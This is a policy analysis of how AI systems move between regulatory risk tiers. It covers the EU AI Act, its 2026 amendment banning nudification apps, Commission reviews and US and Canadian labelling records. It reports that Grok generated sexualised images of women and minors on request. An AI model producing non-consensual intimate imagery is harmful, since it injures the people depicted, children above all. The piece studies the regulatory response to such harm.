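The 2024 Act applied the same disclosure rules to sexual deepfakes made with image generators as to other deepfakes. Those rules were not yet in force when the main scandal broke. They took effect on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations* (2026).

In late December 2025, the social network X added image editing to its chatbot Grok, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU moves to regulate AI nudification but key challenges remain*. Users began asking Grok to undress women in photographs, and some of the pictures showed minors. Heinz and Batista Cabanas put the output at about 6,700 sexualised images an hour by early January, while European Newsroom's *Nudification blocks the EU's struggle for more safety online* gives a total of at least 6,700 for 5 and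 6 January. The hourly figure is more likely to be right because it matches a 24-hour count by the researcher Genevieve Oh that Bloomberg reported at the time.

The law then changed within a year:

- On 5 January 2026, a Commission spokesman called the images illegal and "disgusting", according to Agence Europe's *European Commission “takes very seriously” sexual ‘deepfakes’ of minors*. The Commission opened an investigation into X under the DSA later that month.
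- By 15 January, 57 members of the European Parliament (MEPs) had called for a ban under the AI Act. MLex's *EU lawmakers call for banning AI-generated nudity apps under AI Act* (2026) noted that the Commission had missed its August 2025 deadline for reviewing the banned practices.
- In February, France and Spain proposed adding a ban to the AI Omnibus, the amending law already under negotiation. Stieffatre's *France and Spain want to amend AI Act* quotes their text, which covered systems "intended to" produce such images.
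- In March, the Commission told MEPs that the existing Act did not ban these systems, as The Irish Times' *Apps creating child abuse content not banned under existing EU law* (2026) reported. Parliament adopted a negotiating position that included a ban later that month, by 569 votes to 45, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*.
- On 7 May, Parliament and the member states reached a political agreement, which the European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) welcomed. The member states' ambassadors approved it on 13 May, according to Agence Europe's *EU ambassadors approve provisional agreement on AI Omnibus package* (2026).
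- On 20 May, the Commission published its review, which identified a "potential regulatory gap" for these systems.
- On 16 June, Parliament gave its final approval, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). That vote was on the whole Omnibus, so it is not a measure of support for the ban alone.
- On 8 July, the two institutions adopted the law as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July.
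- On 2 December, the ban began to apply, as the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) confirms.

### What drove the change?

Legislators agreed on the ban 13 days before the Commission published its review, so the published review can't have prompted it. A footnote in the review still described the Omnibus as under negotiation. Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament reach agreement to simplify AI rules* says the ban came "in the wake of the Grok scandal", and the dates support that explanation.

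The Commission's analysis may also have helped by making it harder to argue that the AI Act already dealt with nudification. The analysis, which MEPs had by March, concluded that the bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people could not cover nudification, because the software doesn't manipulate its victims into harmful behaviour. Even so, the Commission was slow to support a new ban. Agence Europe's *Explicit ban on AI models that generate sexual deepfakes* reported that Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told four MEPs that existing laws, starting with the DSA, already secured a degree of compliance. However, Tech Policy Press explains that the DSA can apply to Grok, because it is part of X, but not to a standalone nudification app.

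Much of the evidence in the review was older than the scandal. Nude deepfakes had already come up in responses to the 2025 consultation and in the incident reports. A review delivered on time could have described the gap about four months before X released the editing tool. But it might have changed nothing, because most of the member states the Commission consulted in May 2025 saw no need to amend the list of bans.

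Timing also helped, because only new legislation can change that list. The Commission had proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, mainly to delay and simplify other parts of the Act. The Greens added the ban to Parliament's version through an amendment, according to Greens/EFA's *AI nudifier ban will protect women and children in EU*. Michael McNamara, a liberal MEP who led Parliament's negotiations, also takes credit for bringing the issue into the Omnibus in Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push*. Without an open bill, both would probably have had to wait much longer.

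The old tier may have gone out of date, or it may have been wrong from the start. The new law cites technological and social developments since 2024, including the widespread use of these systems. But in 2019 the company Deeptrace found 14,678 deepfake videos online and classified 96% of them as non-consensual pornography. DeepNude, an app that generated fake nudes from photos of women, appeared the same year. The Commission could therefore have known in 2021 what people mostly used deepfakes for. Deepfakes later became easier to make, and more people could make them. For sexual deepfakes, disclosure looks like a mistake from the start that better technology made much worse.

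### How the new test works

*Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the regulation, contains the text of the ban. The ban covers realistic material that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts, or shows the person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. It separately covers child sexual abuse material, including wholly synthetic images, regardless of consent.

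A provider breaks the ban if making such material is the system's intended purpose. It also breaks the ban if all of these are true:

1. The output is reasonably foreseeable, given the system's design, training, capabilities or features.
2. Users can reproduce it without significant technical modification.
3. The provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

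| Invented example | Likely result for the provider |
|---|---|
| App sold for undressing photos of strangers | Banned |
| General image generator that undresses people on request and has no working filter | Banned |
| The same generator with effective filters, from a provider that fixes reported ways around them | Allowed |
| Generator that makes such images only after a user substantially retrains it | Probably allowed |
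| App that makes explicit images of adults, with a reliable way to collect and prove their consent | Allowed |
| Editor that brightens an existing nude photo of an adult | Allowed |

INHOPE's *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), a guide from an association of hotlines for reporting child abuse images, stresses that the ban does not cover all image generators. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, puts the maximum fine for breaking the ban at €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A generative AI provider that does not mark its output in machine-readable form risks a fine of €15 million or 3%.

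The original French and Spanish wording might well not have covered Grok, because X could have said it intended Grok as a general assistant. The final version goes beyond the provider's stated purpose and also covers what the system can do and how well its safeguards work. AlgorithmWatch (2026), a group that studies the effects of automated systems, had noted in April that general-purpose AI was making such material much easier to create.

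Under the new test, some changes in a system's risk can also change its legal status without anyone amending a list. Suppose a provider upgrades an image model that was too crude to make a convincing nude. If the new version can make one easily and its filters are poor, the system becomes illegal. The same could happen if users find a way around a good filter and the provider does nothing about it. In Black and Baldwin's terms, a general image generator is now lawful only while it remains a net low risk.

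This flexibility makes compliance harder to judge. The article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the output, while the law's explanatory text accepts measures that "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. A filter that fails once in 10,000 attempts could meet one standard but not the other. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). Open models are another difficulty, because a provider can't repair copies that people have already downloaded. The law's only guidance is that corrective measures should be reasonable given how the provider released the system.

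Heinz and Batista Cabanas write that the ban also targets users, but it only prohibits a "deployer" from using a system to make the banned material. The AI Act's definition of that term excludes personal, non-professional use. A photographer who makes such images for a business would be covered, but a teenager who makes them of a classmate would have to be dealt with under criminal law, which still varies between member states.

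The ban also wouldn't normally cover many of the images in the scandal that led to it. Many Grok users asked for pictures of women in bikinis or underwear, but the law excludes partly nude images that don't reveal intimate parts or show sexually explicit activity. An adult whose photo Grok altered in that way may still have a claim under privacy or other laws.

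## Who can move an AI system to another tier, and by what steps?

EU legislators had to pass a new law to ban nudification apps because the AI Act has no quicker way to extend its list of bans. Other tier changes are easier. The European Commission can add a high-risk use to Annex III without a full new law. A provider can take its own product out of the high-risk tier by documenting why an exemption applies. An employer can move a chatbot into that tier, perhaps without realising it, by using it to rank job applicants.

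| Change | Who decides | Main test |
|---|---|---|
| Add a use to Annex III | Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | The use is in one of the eight areas and at least as risky as listed uses |
| Remove a use from Annex III | Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | No significant risk remains and overall protection does not fall |
| Add an area to Annex III, a ban, or a product law to Annex I | Parliament and the Council, on a Commission proposal | None set in advance |
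| Exempt one product that has a listed use | The provider, subject to checks by an authority | One of four conditions applies and the product does not profile people |
| Give an existing product a high-risk purpose | Whoever changes the purpose | The new purpose is high-risk under the Act |

### Adding and removing uses

*Article 7*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets two conditions for adding a use to the list in Annex III. The use must fall within one of the areas the annex already covers: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Its risk must also equal or exceed the risk from uses already on the list.

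The Commission must weigh eleven criteria when it judges that risk. One is how widely people use the system or are likely to use it, so reach can help add a type of use to the list, even though it doesn't affect how a single product is classified. Others include harm that has already happened, whether people can opt out, and whether they can easily reverse the result. The Commission must also consider the benefits, and whether other EU laws already prevent the harm or offer redress. That last criterion supports the Commission's reliance on the DSA when it leaves recommenders in the bottom tier. None of the criteria mentions capability, although a more capable system may score worse on potential harm.

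The comparison with listed uses is harder than it sounds. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, point out that the Commission has never published a method for calculating risk. They also show that the answer can depend on how one combines probability and severity. Take two invented uses:

- Use A harms one person in 1,000, with a severity of 10.
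- Use B harms one person in 100,000, with a severity of 1,000.

Multiplying gives 0.01 for both, so they are equally risky. Gasiola and colleagues think the Act implies a "severity-first" approach, which would rank use B higher. That approach makes it harder to list uses that do a little harm to a great many people, such as ranking a news feed. The Act requires the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, to develop an "objective and participative" method for these reviews, according to the European Commission's *Article 112*.

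A use can't be removed from the list just because it would no longer qualify to be added. The Commission can remove it only if it no longer poses any significant risk and removing it would not lower the overall level of protection. Suppose better software made a listed use much safer than everything else on the list, but still left a significant risk. The Commission couldn't remove it, though it probably couldn't add the same use if it had never been listed. The tier of such a use therefore depends on whether legislators listed it in 2024.

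### How a delegated act becomes law

The Commission changes the list by delegated act. The steps below come from the European Commission's *Article 97*, which includes the July 2026 amendments:

1. The Commission consults experts whom the member states have chosen.
2. It adopts the act and sends it to Parliament and the Council (the member states' governments) at the same time.
3. Each has three months to object, and either can extend this period by another three months.
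4. If neither objects, the act enters into force. It can do so sooner if both tell the Commission that they won't object.

Neither Parliament nor the Council can amend the Commission's text, so each has to accept or reject all of it. Under the EU treaties, Parliament needs a majority of all its members to object, currently 361 of 720, so abstentions and absences help the Commission. Either institution can also revoke the Commission's power, although acts already in force would remain in force.

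The Commission's power to amend Annex III lasts for five years from 1 August 2024 and is automatically extended for another five unless Parliament or the Council opposes the extension at least three months before the end. The Commission must review the annex every year during that time, but it can act without waiting for a review, and a review doesn't oblige it to change anything.

Article 7 is in a part of the Act that starts to apply to listed uses on 2 December 2027, so the Commission arguably cannot change the list until then, even though it must already review it every year. One could reply that the five-year period has been running since 2024, which would make little sense if the Commission could not yet use the power. The dispute has few practical consequences for now, because the Commission told member states, in answers recorded in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025), that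 no system counts as high-risk until that part of the Act applies.

### Changes that need a new law

The Commission must report by 2 August 2028, and every four years after that, on whether Annex III needs new or broader areas. It must review the bans every year. In both cases it can only propose legislation, which takes effect only if Parliament and the Council pass it. This is probably because the treaties reserve the "essential elements" of a law for legislators, and banning a product or regulating a whole new field is hard to classify as non-essential.

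Annex I, the list of product laws, also changes only by legislation. The 2026 Omnibus moved machinery to a section of that annex where most of the AI Act's duties don't apply directly. It also narrowed the definition of a "safety component", according to the Future of Life Institute's copy. AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer qualifies, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. A manufacturer's software can therefore leave the high-risk tier even though nobody has changed it or learned anything new about it.

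The Omnibus also lets the Commission reduce duties without changing a system's tier, so a count of tier changes would not include these reductions. By August 2027, the Commission must specify which requirements may be limited for high-risk products whose own safety laws protect people at least as well.

### The provider's own exemption

A product with a use on the Annex III list can still escape the high-risk tier. The European Commission's *Article 6* sets out four grounds, and its draft guidelines give examples:

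| Ground for exemption | Example |
|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for |
| Improving finished human work | Making a written text clearer without changing its conclusion |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Flagging a teacher's unusual marks for a person to review |
| Preparatory task | Finding the legal provisions an official will need |

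A provider needs only one ground to qualify for the exemption. Under the European Commission's draft, the provider doesn't have to show separately that the risk is low, and some risk may remain. The exemption therefore depends on the task, not on the number of people affected. A product that profiles people can never qualify.

The draft also addresses the loophole that Paz described, in which a company splits a high-risk system into harmless-looking modules. If the modules together influence a decision about someone, the Commission would classify them as one system. This should work when one company designs the whole system, but an authority may struggle to work out how a customer has combined several suppliers' products.

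A provider that claims the exemption must write down its reasons before release and register the product in an EU database. In 2025, the Commission wanted to drop registration, arguing that the written assessment, complaints and fines were enough of a deterrent. Legislators kept it but shortened the form, so providers no longer have to summarize their reasons. Outsiders will be able to see which ground a provider relied on, but not why. A provider that thinks its product isn't on the list doesn't have to document or register anything.

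National authorities can overturn a provider's finding that its product is exempt from the high-risk tier. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 80*, an authority with sufficient reason to doubt that finding must evaluate the product. If it concludes that the product is high-risk, it must order the provider to comply and can set a deadline. The provider faces a fine if it misses the deadline or if it chose the lower tier to get around the rules.

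Gasiola and colleagues warn that providers have an incentive to seek low tiers and might adjust whatever a regulator measures, which they call "risk hacking". The incentive is easy to express for a company that cares only about money. It saves by wrongly claiming the exemption when:

probability of detection × (fine + cost of compliance) < cost of compliance

If compliance costs €500,000 and a company caught evading the rules must pay that plus a €2 million fine (both figures are invented), evasion saves money on average whenever the probability of detection is below 20%. A company with a plausible argument for the lower tier risks less, because if it loses, it can usually comply late and avoid the fine. It then saves money on average unless detection is certain. This leniency is fair to companies that misread an unclear law, but it also means that borderline cases will tend to start in the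 lower tier. Nobody can yet measure how often this happens, because the rules for listed uses have not taken effect.

The Commission can also adjust the four grounds by delegated act. It may add or loosen a ground if concrete and reliable evidence shows that some listed systems pose no significant risk, and it must delete one if similar evidence shows that this is necessary to maintain protection. It has no comparable duty to add a dangerous use to Annex III.

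### Updates after release

The provider of a high-risk system must assess whether it meets the Act's requirements before selling it. A later change is a "substantial modification" if the provider didn't plan for it in that assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. A substantially modified system needs a new assessment. A customer or distributor that makes such a change takes over the provider's duties.

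This rule requires new checks on systems already in the high-risk tier but doesn't move other systems into it. A minimal-risk product has no original assessment to compare with, so an upgrade that makes it far more capable triggers no review unless the product's purpose also changes.

Even within the high-risk tier, many updates fall below the threshold for a new assessment. In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) give retraining, recalibration and shifts in accuracy for particular groups as examples of changes that may not need one. After such a change, a doctor who has learned when to trust a diagnostic tool may get a different answer for the same patient data and be unable to tell why. Their argument is conceptual, and they don't estimate how common this is. They don't want every update to trigger an assessment or a notice, and they propose disclosing only updates above a set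 threshold because users would soon ignore notices about every update.

It is still unclear what counts as a substantial modification. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, noted in June that the AI Office was still writing guidelines on the term. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin is exempt until its design changes significantly, which the Act's explanatory text treats as equivalent to a substantial modification. A private company's old hiring tool could therefore gain a million users and remain exempt if its design stayed much the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

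### A chatbot that ranks job applicants

Suppose a furniture company subscribes to a general chatbot. In January 2028 its HR department starts pasting in CVs and asking it for a ranked shortlist.

Ranking applicants is on the Annex III list, and none of the exemptions would apply. The European Commission's draft excludes scoring and ranking from "narrow procedural" tasks, and judging how well someone would do a job is normally profiling. This is true even if a manager reads the shortlist and makes the final choice. If the company only asked the chatbot to convert CVs to a standard format, an exemption would probably apply.

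Who has the main duties depends on what the chatbot's provider has told its customers:

- If the provider advertises the chatbot for almost any task and doesn't consistently exclude hiring, the draft treats hiring as part of its purpose. The chatbot was then high-risk before the furniture company subscribed. Its provider has the main duties, and the furniture company has the lighter duties of a user.
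- If the provider has clearly excluded hiring in all its materials, the chatbot was not high-risk on this ground. The furniture company has arguably changed its purpose, and under the European Commission's *Article 25* it becomes the provider of a high-risk system. That rule expressly includes general-purpose systems.

In the second case, a furniture company would have to document and test a system it didn't build. The original provider must normally help by supplying technical documents, information about known weaknesses and access for testing. But under the 2026 text, a provider doesn't have to help if it has clearly specified that its system must not become high-risk. The furniture company would then have most of the responsibility without much of the information it needs, so its realistic options would be to stop using the system this way or to buy a product made for recruitment.

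It is also unclear whether pasting CVs into an unaltered chatbot "modifies" its purpose. The law defines purpose by reference to the provider's materials, which the furniture company hasn't changed. If ordinary use doesn't count, nobody is the provider of a high-risk system, although applicants face the same ranking as in the first case. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines that should explain when the rule applies. A broad reading would cover this case, but it would also turn thousands of small employers into AI providers, many of them without knowing it.

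### The same change in Washington and Ottawa

A US federal agency that ranked applicants this way would itself decide whether the presumption that federal hiring is high-impact holds. It would ask whether the output is "a principal basis" for the decision, and would not have to consider what the seller intended. A decision can have several principal bases, so a ranking could be one of them alongside an interview. An agency could still argue that its managers barely looked at the ranking, so human involvement can lower the tier under the US rules but not under the EU's.

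In Canada, a federal department would redo its questionnaire after such a change, and the new score would set the level. No legislator or central regulator has to act first in either country, so both schemes can respond within weeks. But they rely on the organisation that wants to use the system to notice the change and report it honestly. They also cover only the government's own use of AI, so neither would apply to the furniture company.

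### Should the procedure be faster?

Companies have good reason to want tiers to change slowly. A firm may spend a year designing, testing and documenting a product, and investors will hesitate if its tier could rise just before launch. The Commission cited legal certainty when it proposed delaying the high-risk rules until technical standards and other guidance were available, or until fixed dates at the latest. As CERRE explains, Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates alone. Companies now know when the rules start, but the standards may not be ready by then, which would leave companies less certain about what the rules require.

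The other argument for slowness is democratic. Deciding which harms deserve regulation involves values, so elected politicians should answer for the decision. A delegated act weakens that accountability because it becomes law if they do nothing. Speed can also make rules less stable. The current US memorandum, issued after a change of president, replaced one that was about a year old.

However, providers can update a model several times, and a product can gain millions of users, in the months that Parliament and the Council have to object. Slow procedures also keep overly strict tiers in place, which hurts small companies most because they have the fewest resources for unnecessary paperwork.

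However, the objection period is probably not the main obstacle. Legislators already had a bill open and adopted the nudification ban little more than six months after the Grok scandal began, about as long as an extended objection period alone. A delegated act would take longer if the Commission first spent a year gathering evidence.

It seems reasonable to reserve new bans and new areas for legislators while letting the Commission act faster on individual uses within areas legislators have already approved, as the AI Act largely does. A delegated act could also set a later start date for the duties so that companies have time to adapt, which would answer much of the objection about certainty. A weakness is that the Commission has no duty to list a use, even if it reviews that use year after year and finds growing evidence of harm.

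### Cases that no delegated act could have reached

Most of the applications that became more consequential lie outside this power, however quickly the Commission might have used it.

| Case | Could the Commission have added it to Annex III? |
|---|---|
| Social media feeds that rank news | Probably not, because their providers intend them to hold attention and not to serve democratic processes |
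| Spam filters that hide campaign email | Probably not, for the same reason |
| Software that closes people's email accounts | Possibly, if the Commission could show that email is an "essential private service" |
| Companion chatbots and talking game characters | Probably not, because no area covers emotional support or entertainment |
| Nudification apps | Not as a ban, and no area clearly covers making images |
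| AI agents built only for fighter jets | No, because the whole Act excludes them |

The draft guidelines treat systems that optimise the targeting of political advertising, including specialised recommenders, as already on the high-risk list. They do the same for a platform that ranks self-employed workers for customers, which gives some support to MLex's idea that ranking systems could become high-risk through the employment area. But customers hire those workers for tasks, so a video feed that affects a creator's income is a less obvious fit.

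## How often have tiers been revised, and how quickly?

By early December 2026, the European Commission had not added or removed any uses in Annex III, and the EU had made all its formal changes to the AI Act's tiers through a single amending law. US agencies relabelled up to 4% of the AI uses that researchers could trace from 2024 to 2025, mostly because the government had changed the test. Canada's record is too small to calculate a rate from.

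### The Commission's first annual review

Every year the Commission must check whether the AI Act's lists of bans and high-risk uses need changing. Its first report was due in August 2025. In March 2026 the Commission told a member of the European Parliament to expect it in April (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI Act's bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April*). The report came out on 20 May, more than nine months late.

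The European Commission gathered evidence by questioning the member states in May and June 2025, holding a public consultation that summer, and analysing 3,791 incidents from an OECD database. The incidents dated from January 2024 to May 2025, so even the newest was almost a year old when the Commission's report appeared.

The consultation drew 547 responses, including 150 from companies, 93 from associations and 56 from civil society groups. Around 20% of respondents wanted to add to Annex III or extend it, and just over 10% proposed new bans. Most did not support removing anything from either list. The Commission counted people who skipped these questions as satisfied with the lists, so the remaining roughly 80% did not necessarily endorse Annex III.

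The Commission then sorted the incidents. It gave only rough shares, and the numbers below are calculated from them.

| Type of incident | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the AI Act, or covered well enough by other EU law (such as privacy and copyright disputes) | Almost half | Up to 1,900 |
| AI in regulated products, mainly medical devices and self-driving vehicles | About 10% | 380 |
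| Missing labels on deepfakes, or hypothetical harm only | The remainder | 370 or more |
| Possibly a banned practice, or similar to one | About 20% | 760 |
| In one of the eight Annex III areas | About 10% | 380 |

The Commission examined only the last two groups more closely. It judged that a substantial portion of the incidents in Annex III areas involved uses already on the list, such as software that scans CVs. Others appeared less serious than the listed uses, including cameras that detect traffic offences. The remaining incidents, which the Commission called a "considerable number", were in a listed area but not clearly covered by any listed use. These are the most likely to show that the list is out of date, and there were fewer than 380 of them in 17 months.

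That figure is weak evidence because the OECD database uses software to collect incidents from public sources, mostly news stories. It therefore records what journalists write about, such as a chatbot that swears at children. It can miss less visible cases, such as a tenant rejected by screening software, who may never learn that software was involved. The database entries are also short, and the Commission could not classify some incidents because it had too little information.

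### What the Commission decided to monitor

The Commission identified one possible gap in the bans (nudification apps) and proposed no change to Annex III. It put several other uses on a monitoring list, including the companion and self-help chatbots discussed earlier.

| Use | Why the Commission did not act yet |
|---|---|
| Deciding applications for driving, firearms or explosives permits | Scant evidence of high risk |
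| Screening tenants, or deciding who gets a phone or energy contract | Guidelines may clarify some cases; more data on harm needed |
| Pricing or assessing risk for motor, home or disability insurance | The same |
| Debt collection | Unclear how widely companies use it and what harm it does |
| Infrastructure software that is not a safety component | The same |
| Political disinformation, mostly deepfakes | Other laws cover part of it; guidelines may clarify the rest |
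| Scams and financial fraud | Existing bans may apply if the financial harm is significant |
| Emotion recognition in migration | No evidence that the high-risk duties are too weak |
| Addictive design | Existing bans and consumer law may cover the worst cases |
| Creating malware | Other EU laws seem to cover it |

The Commission's reason for not reclassifying emotion recognition is weak. Several respondents wanted a ban on its use in migration, where it is currently high-risk. The Commission replied that it had no empirical evidence that the high-risk duties would fail to protect people, but those duties had not yet taken effect, so nobody could have had such evidence.

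Member states made a similar argument about the whole of Annex III. They generally considered changes premature because the high-risk rules did not yet apply and the guidelines on them were still to come. This is a good reason not to rewrite existing entries, since nobody knows how well they work, but it is less convincing as a reason not to add missing uses. The test for adding a use is whether it is at least as risky as those already listed, and people can observe harm from debt-collection software even if the rules for CV-scanning software have not started to apply. Most member states also saw no need for new bans, but a year later their governments agreed to ban nudification apps.

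The standards consultant Adam Leon Smith thought the passage on therapy chatbots was the most revealing part of the report. In *The Commission reviewed its AI list*, Smith (2026) objects that these products have "caused documented deaths in Europe" and still fall outside the high-risk tier. The word "caused" is too strong for the evidence from the Belgian case, which rests on a widow's account. But Smith is right that the Commission examined a product facing serious allegations and left it off the list.

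The Commission said its next assessment was due in 2026, but it does not appear to have published one by early December. It also said the high-risk rules would be easier to judge with practical experience. The rules for listed uses start in December 2027, after the 2025, 2026 and 2027 reviews are due. If the Commission keeps waiting for that experience, the 2028 review is the first that could draw on it.

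A count of formal changes also leaves out reclassifications made through guidelines. The Commission left several suggestions to be addressed in its guidelines on high-risk systems, including whether some disinformation tools already fall under the entry on influencing elections. If the Commission decides in the guidelines that they do, providers will have to treat those tools as high-risk even though the text of the list has not changed. This may be the quickest way to update a tier.

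### Duties that were postponed or narrowed

The AI Omnibus, the amending law of July 2026, changed the high-risk tier more than the annual review did. It delayed the duties for Annex III uses by 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the duties for AI in Annex I products by 12 months, to 2 August 2028. The law took effect on 27 July, six days before the Annex III duties would have begun.

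Legislators' practical reason was that the harmonised standards were late. These are technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, and companies can follow them to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to the European Parliament's timeline, the Commission requested the standards in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one, on quality management, in October 2026, when the rest were still in development. A small company that had to comply in August 2026 would have had to guess what "appropriate" accuracy or human oversight meant.

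The delay did not move any system to a lower tier. A program that ranks job applicants is still classified as high-risk, but until December 2027 its provider has none of the main duties that make the classification useful to applicants. A study of tiers alone would therefore miss the biggest change of 2026.

The postponement also lets more systems qualify for the exemption for those already on the market when the rules start. According to the explanatory text of the Omnibus, published by the Council of the EU, this exemption covers a whole type and model, so a provider that has lawfully sold one unit before the deadline can keep selling others of the same design. Every private-sector system launched during the extra 16 months can therefore benefit, which gives providers a reason to launch before December 2027.

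The Omnibus also narrowed the high-risk tier by changing the definition of a "safety component". According to the explanatory text, the old definition was unclear and risked extending the tier "beyond what is justified". Legislators were correcting what they saw as an error in the 2024 text, and nothing suggests that the software removed from the tier had become safer in the intervening two years.

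Moving machinery to another part of Annex I may affect safety less than it appears to, because legislators also told the Commission to write requirements that match the AI Act's into the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. If the Commission does so on time, manufacturers will have similar duties under that law. Otherwise there will be a gap.

Between August 2024 and December 2026, the EU added two related bans (on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent and on AI that makes child sexual abuse material), narrowed one definition, and moved one group of products to another law. It made all these changes through the Omnibus, about seven and a half months after the Commission proposed it. Colorado repealed its high-risk tier before it ever applied.

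### What happened when US agencies changed the test

US federal agencies publish yearly inventories of their AI uses, so individual uses can be followed over time. For 2025, 41 agencies reported more than 3,600 uses, 69% more than in 2024, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). Some of this growth comes from better reporting. NASA's count rose from 18 to 425, mainly because it began to include research and development, the agency told FedScoop (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*).

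The government changed its labels between the 2024 and 2025 inventories. In 2024, agencies labelled a use "rights-impacting" or "safety-impacting" if it controlled or significantly influenced an outcome. In 2025, they labelled a use "high-impact" if its output was a principal basis for an outcome. The number of uses with these labels rose from 351 to 445, but their share of all inventoried uses fell from 16.5% to 12.3%.

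Brookings was able to match more than 1,000 uses across the two years by agency and name.

| Label in 2024 | Label in 2025 | Number of uses |
|---|---|---|
| Raised | Raised | 175 |
| Raised | None | 32 |
| None | Raised | 8 |
| None | None | More than 785 |

About 15% of the 207 uses with a raised label in 2024 lost it, while 8 of the roughly 800 without one (about 1%) gained it. The upgraded uses include some in health care billing and diagnosis. The downgraded uses include nine law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice, and tools that triage threats for FBI field offices.

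If 1% of unlabelled uses moved up every year, about 5% would do so within five years. But this rate is a poor guide to how often AI becomes riskier, because the test also changed. The new "principal basis" test is narrower, so it lowered labels and probably prevented some upgrades. In more than half of the downgrades, the agency's reason was that the AI's output was not the principal basis for a decision. These downgrades resulted from the amended criteria, and the systems themselves may not have changed.

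The matching also favours uses whose tier stayed the same. Some agencies don't keep a permanent ID for each use, so Brookings had to rely on names, and it matched only about half of the 2024 inventory. An agency may well rename a tool when it gives it a new job, so the uses most likely to have changed tier may also be the most likely to drop out of the comparison.

### Uses that agencies argued out of the tier

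The 2025 inventory has a new category for uses that the government presumes are high-impact but that the agency decided were not. It contains 110 uses, or about one for every four labelled high-impact. Valerie Wirtschafter, who analysed the data for Brookings, told FedScoop that many agencies gave the principal-basis test as their reason, and she called the definition "extremely narrow".

Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the earlier policy in the Biden White House, thinks the "principal basis" wording confuses some officials and gives others a loophole. AI in government usually informs a person's decision, and it can be hard to say whether the AI was a principal basis for it. She thinks it would be much easier to ask whether the AI was part of the decision at all.

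That question would be easier to answer, but using it would also label many minor tools, such as a program that puts a case file in date order, which is in some sense part of the decision. A presumption based on broad categories is bound to include harmless uses, so some of the 110 exemptions are probably right, but nobody can say how many without an outside check.

The timing of some revisions is another reason to interpret them cautiously. Agencies had until April 2026 to bring certain high-impact uses into line with the minimum practices or stop them. Around that deadline, several agencies edited their inventories, in some cases removing the high-impact label. Officials may have reviewed a use properly for the first time and found that the label was wrong. But removing the label also removes the need to comply, and readers can't tell from the edited inventory which reason led to the change.

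Keeping the high-impact label did not ensure that a use met the label's requirements. Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of the required information on testing, monitoring or appeals.

### Canada's small sample

Canada has published too few assessment questionnaires to provide a good record of tier changes, although its rules require a new assessment whenever a system's functionality or scope changes. Kaye's *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* reports that departments had published only 22 by August 2024, more than five years after the rules took effect. Nearly half came from the immigration department.

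Nobody seems to have published how many assessments departments have redone or whether any project changed level. Even a complete count would provide little evidence, because if Canadian projects moved up at the US rate of 1% a year, 22 of them would produce one upgrade roughly every four and a half years.

The criteria have changed more often than that. The team that runs the questionnaire has added questions about personal and de-identified data and adjusted the scoring to match. In 2023 it added an evaluation of how a system affects different groups, such as women, older people and people with disabilities. A project that scored just below a cut-off on the original questionnaire might score above it on the current one, so its published level could be out of date even if the project hasn't changed.

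The government has also revised the directive behind the questionnaire. It originally planned to review the directive every six months, or about eight times in the first four years. It had completed three reviews by April 2023, when it changed the interval to two years, and it amended the directive again in June 2025. The original timetable was probably too ambitious, because departments need time to apply one version before anyone can learn from it, and frequent revisions make old and new scores harder to compare.

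### How long people waited

For the applications in the earlier sections, the table gives the date of the first well-documented harm, the first law that dealt with it, and the date that law's duties began. Where there is no such law, the waiting time is counted up to December 2026.

| Case | First documented harm | First legal change | Duties apply | Time from harm to duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
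| War footage that filters removed from YouTube | August 2017 | DSA, October 2022 (reasons and appeals) | August 2023 | 6 years |
| Hatred on Facebook in Myanmar | March 2018 | DSA, October 2022 (risk assessments) | August 2023 | 5 years 5 months |
| Sexual deepfakes, EU | 2019 | Ban, July 2026 | December 2026 | About 7 years |
| Companion chatbots, New York | March 2023 | State law, May 2025 | November 2025 | 2 years 8 months |
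| Companion chatbots, EU | March 2023 | No specific law | – | 3 years 9 months so far |
| Campaign email that filters hid, US | 2022 | None | – | More than 4 years so far |
| Talking game characters, EU | May 2025 | No specific law | – | 1 year 7 months so far |

The deepfake ban is the only row in which the EU changed the AI Act's own tiers, because the DSA is a separate law. For New York, the table measures the wait from the death reported in Belgium, which New York legislators may not have known about. Measuring from Sewell Setzer's death in February 2024 would shorten the wait to 1 year 9 months.

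The choice of starting point matters even more for sexual deepfakes. The wait was about seven years from the time researchers first counted the videos, but only about eleven months from the Grok scandal. The longer figure shows how long people went without this protection, and the shorter one shows how fast legislators can move when a bill is open and almost everyone is angry.

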